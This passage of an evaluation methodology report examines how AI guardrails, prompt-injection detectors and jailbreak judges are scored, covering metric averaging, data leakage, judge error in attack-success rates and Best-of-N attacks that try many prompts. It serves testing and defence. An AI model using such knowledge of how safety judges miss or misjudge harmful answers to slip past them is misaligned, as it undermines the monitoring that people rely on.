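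Retraining on shuffled labels would not detect leakage through near copies if each item received its own random label, because the labels of two copies would then be unrelated. To detect this leakage, the evaluator has to give all copies of a prompt the same shuffled label.

The F1 of 84.4% published for the shuffled-label check also cannot come from the procedure as described. Gate flags about 70% of the items at the headline threshold and 73% at the other, so its F1 against shuffled labels would be about 71% or 73%. Flagging every item would give an F1 of 84.4%, so the software may have chosen the best threshold for the shuffled labels.

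### Turning many benchmarks into one number

A report that covers many benchmarks usually combines the results into one score, and the type of average can change which detector ranks first. Suppose three detectors have the following recall on three kinds of attack.

| | Detector A | Detector B | Detector C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall on the three kinds | 99%, 99%, 45% | 95%, 85%, 58% | 77%, 77%, 77% |
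| Arithmetic mean | **81.0%** | 79.3% | 77.0% |
| Geometric mean | 76.1% | **77.7%** | 77.0% |
| Harmonic mean | 70.7% | 75.9% | **77.0%** |

Each of the three detectors ranks first under a different average: the arithmetic, geometric or harmonic mean. The arithmetic mean is the sum of the scores divided by their number. The geometric mean is the cube root of the product of the three scores. The harmonic mean is the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals, so low scores reduce it more than they reduce the other two means.

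If the three kinds of attack are equally common, the arithmetic mean is the share of all attacks that the detector catches. For other mixtures, the operator can weight the scores by how common each kind is. But attackers who can choose their method will use the one that works best, so the lowest score matters most. Detector A would stop only 45% of their attempts. The other two means lie between the arithmetic mean and the lowest score, and do not give the share of attacks caught in any particular mixture of traffic.

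For each dataset in its leaderboard of guard models, HiveTrace takes the harmonic mean of 1 − FPR and 1 − FNR. It combines the scores for related datasets with another harmonic mean, then combines the group scores with a geometric mean. This prevents high scores on several easy datasets from masking a detector's failure on another. HiveTrace says the geometric mean penalises imbalance "more strongly", which is true compared with the arithmetic mean but not with the harmonic mean.

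Unlike F1, the dataset score does not depend on prevalence, but it weights the two error rates equally. A detector with an FPR of 5% and an FNR of 20% scores 86.9%, and so does one with the rates reversed. If 1% of traffic is harmful and a miss is as bad as ten false alarms, the first detector's weighted error total is 0.70 times the total with no detector, and the second's is 2.03 times. HiveTrace also plots the two error rates separately, so readers can see the difference. It acknowledges that it publishes no confidence intervals or sample sizes and that small differences in rank may be due to chance.

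Artificial Analysis ranks guardrails by the arithmetic mean of their F1 scores on three datasets. F1 depends on the proportion of positive examples in a dataset, so a guardrail with the same error rates on all three can still have a different F1 score on each. The comparison also shows recall and false alarms in separate charts, so readers can compare guardrails on each measure.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a much stricter measure of accuracy. These models classify text under a written policy included in their input. In OpenAI's internal test, a model receives several policies at once, and its answer counts as correct only if its label is right for every policy. By this measure, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b scores 46.3%, compared with 32.5% for gpt-oss-120b, the model it was trained from.

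These figures probably understate how accurate both models are on a single policy. With ten policies and independent errors, accuracies of 46.3% and 32.5% would correspond to about 92.6% and 89.4% per policy, and the gap between the models would shrink from about 14 points to about three. OpenAI does not give the number of policies, so readers cannot do this calculation for the actual test.

The accuracy also combines false alarms and misses, and OpenAI does not report how many texts violate no policy. If half violated none, a classifier that never flagged anything would be 50% accurate and beat both models. On two public datasets, OpenAI reports only F1. It does disclose that the new models score slightly below two of its other models on ToxicChat, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better.

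Reports can also list benchmark results separately instead of averaging them. The *HarmAug-Guard* page in Mozilla.ai's documentation for its any-guardrail library lists 11 benchmark results for this small safety classifier, with the metric, the kind of threshold and the testing software for each. The classifier's false positive rate is 1.8% on one set of harmless prompts and 28.8% on another, a difference that an average would hide.

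The table also has columns for dataset version and overlap with the training data, but the version is "unspecified" in all 11 rows and the overlap column is blank. A blank could mean there is no overlap or that nobody checked. The ambiguity matters most for WildGuardMix, where the classifier's F1 is 95.8%, almost nine points higher than on any other dataset in the table. Training on part of WildGuardMix could explain the difference.

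The benchmark *PIDS-Bench* (2026) provides fuller records, including fixed data splits, labels from two annotators, the evaluation code, and checksums that let others confirm they have the same files. It also reports results separately for harmless prompts from outside sources and those in a curated set. The table shows the share of each group that each detector blocked.

| Detector | All harmless prompts | Outside sources | Curated |
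|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI | 21.6% | 8.3% | 41.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 18.0% | 23.7% | 9.7% |

The two overall rates are hard to tell apart because their 95% intervals, 19.5–23.8% and 16.1–20.0%, overlap. But ProtectAI blocks about a third as many prompts from outside sources as Llama Guard does, and about four times as many curated prompts. To choose between them, an operator would have to decide which group its users' prompts resemble.

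### How judges' errors enter attack-success rates

Researchers who test jailbreaks usually report an attack-success rate, the share of attempts that get a harmful answer. An automated judge normally decides which answers are harmful, as in AILuminate, so its errors affect the published rate.

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four such judges with the majority verdict of three people on 596 answers from the validation set for HarmBench, a jailbreak benchmark with its own classifier. The last column shows the attack-success rate that each judge's verdicts would give for these answers, calculated from Gao's results.

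| Judge | Precision | Recall | Attack-success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | | | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% |

The rate ranges from 3% to 53% depending only on the judge. The range would probably be smaller with current judges, because the three prompted models are small and Gao did not tune their instructions. The HarmBench classifier may also have an advantage, since its developers built this dataset to validate it.

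Gao recommends multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision. For the HarmBench classifier, this lowers the rate from 53% to 44%, close to the human figure of 45%. The adjustment cannot account for harmful answers that the judge missed, so the rate from Qwen2.5-7B stays at about 8%.

Precision also depends on how often attacks succeed, which is why Gao advises measuring it on the same data as the attack. The HarmBench classifier's results imply an FPR of about 16%. Suppose a defence reduces the true success rate to 5%. The classifier would then report about 20%, and multiplying by the old precision of 83.5% would still give 17%. If the judge's error rates stay the same, a better correction is

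true rate = (reported rate − FPR) / (recall − FPR)

which returns the correct 5%. But error rates can change with the kind of answer. In *JailbreakBench* (2024), the same classifier had an FPR of 26.8%, largely because of false alarms on 100 harmless examples from XSTest. The benchmark's developers chose a different judge with fewer false alarms and noted that this might lower the success rates of all attacks.

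*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges often do little better than chance on answers produced by attacks. Its dataset contains 6,642 human-labelled answers, all of which an automated judge had already classified as harmful. The test is unusually hard because that judge had misclassified every harmless answer in it. The near-chance accuracy therefore does not apply to the full set of answers that an attack produces.

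The paper's figures for the dataset's composition also contradict each other. It gives 1,437 harmful answers as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but the counts imply the reverse. The counts are probably right, since the paper also reports that the least harmful rating was the most common. In that case, only about 22% of the answers that the first judge labeled harmful were harmful. If the percentages are right instead, that figure is 78%, and false alarms are a much smaller problem.

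Attacks that make many attempts are especially likely to produce false successes. One attack in the study, Best-of-N, makes up to 10,000 attempts per request and keeps the answer a judge rates most harmful. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000 and its errors are independent, 1,000 harmless answers have a 63% chance of producing at least one false success. With 10,000 answers, a false success is almost certain. A judge that seems accurate on single answers can therefore greatly inflate the attack's success rate.

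### Surveys of evaluation flaws

In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) examined 30 papers published over ten years at four leading security conferences. The papers cover topics such as malware and network attacks, not the safety of language models. Two reviewers checked each paper for ten kinds of flaw and found at least three of them in every paper.

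| Flaw, present at least in part | Share of the 30 papers |
|---|---|
| Data that do not represent the real problem | 90% |
| Use of information that would not be available in practice, including test data | 73% |
| Unsuitable performance metrics | More than 50% |
| Testing only in the laboratory | More than 50% |

Setting thresholds on test data is another of the ten flaws, but the reviewers often could not tell whether a paper had it, because the paper did not fully describe its tuning. The papers discussed only 22% of the flaws the reviewers found. When Arp and colleagues surveyed the papers' authors, 49 of 135 replied, and they agreed with the reviewers' findings 63% of the time on average.

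Arp and colleagues also ran experiments to measure how much the flaws they counted raise results. In one, they trained malware detectors on harmless apps from Google's app store and malicious apps from Chinese stores, then repeated the test with both kinds of app from Google's store. One detector's recall fell from 96.4% to 84.6%, while its accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%. The detector had partly learned to recognise the store, and accuracy reflected little of the drop in recall because ten of every 11 apps were harmless.

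Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) carried out a similar survey of language-model research in *Chasing Shadows*. They checked all 72 relevant papers published at leading security and software-engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024 for nine flaws. Every paper had at least one, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the flaws. Only 14 of the 72 papers concern the safety of generative AI, so the survey provides little evidence about safety classifiers in particular. The nine flaws also do not include badly chosen metrics or thresholds set on test data.

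The most relevant of the nine is data leakage, which Evertz and colleagues report for 65.2% of the papers in one place and 57% in another. The higher figure includes 27 papers in which leakage was only likely, for example because the test data were online before the model's training ended. Without those papers, it falls to 28%. The likely cases are open to some doubt, because when Evertz and colleagues asked seven language models to complete material from a public dataset of software vulnerabilities, none reproduced any item. This makes strong memorisation less likely, though the models may still have trained on the data.

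They also measured the effect of leakage by adding test items to the training data of a model that detects vulnerable code. Adding 20% of the test items raised F1 by 8 to 11 points, while the HiveTraceGuard-Pro developers found changes of at most 1.4 points when they removed overlapping prompts. The larger effect may be partly because the model trained on the leaked items for ten rounds, and partly because a detector that does poorly on new items can improve more by memorising leaked ones.

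The most common flaw was failing to identify the exact model version. This flaw was fully present in 73.6% of the papers, and none of them discussed it. To see how much this matters, Evertz and colleagues repeated a published hate-speech detection test with three versions of GPT-4, because the original paper named only "GPT-4". Recall for the three versions was 82%, 62% and 41%.
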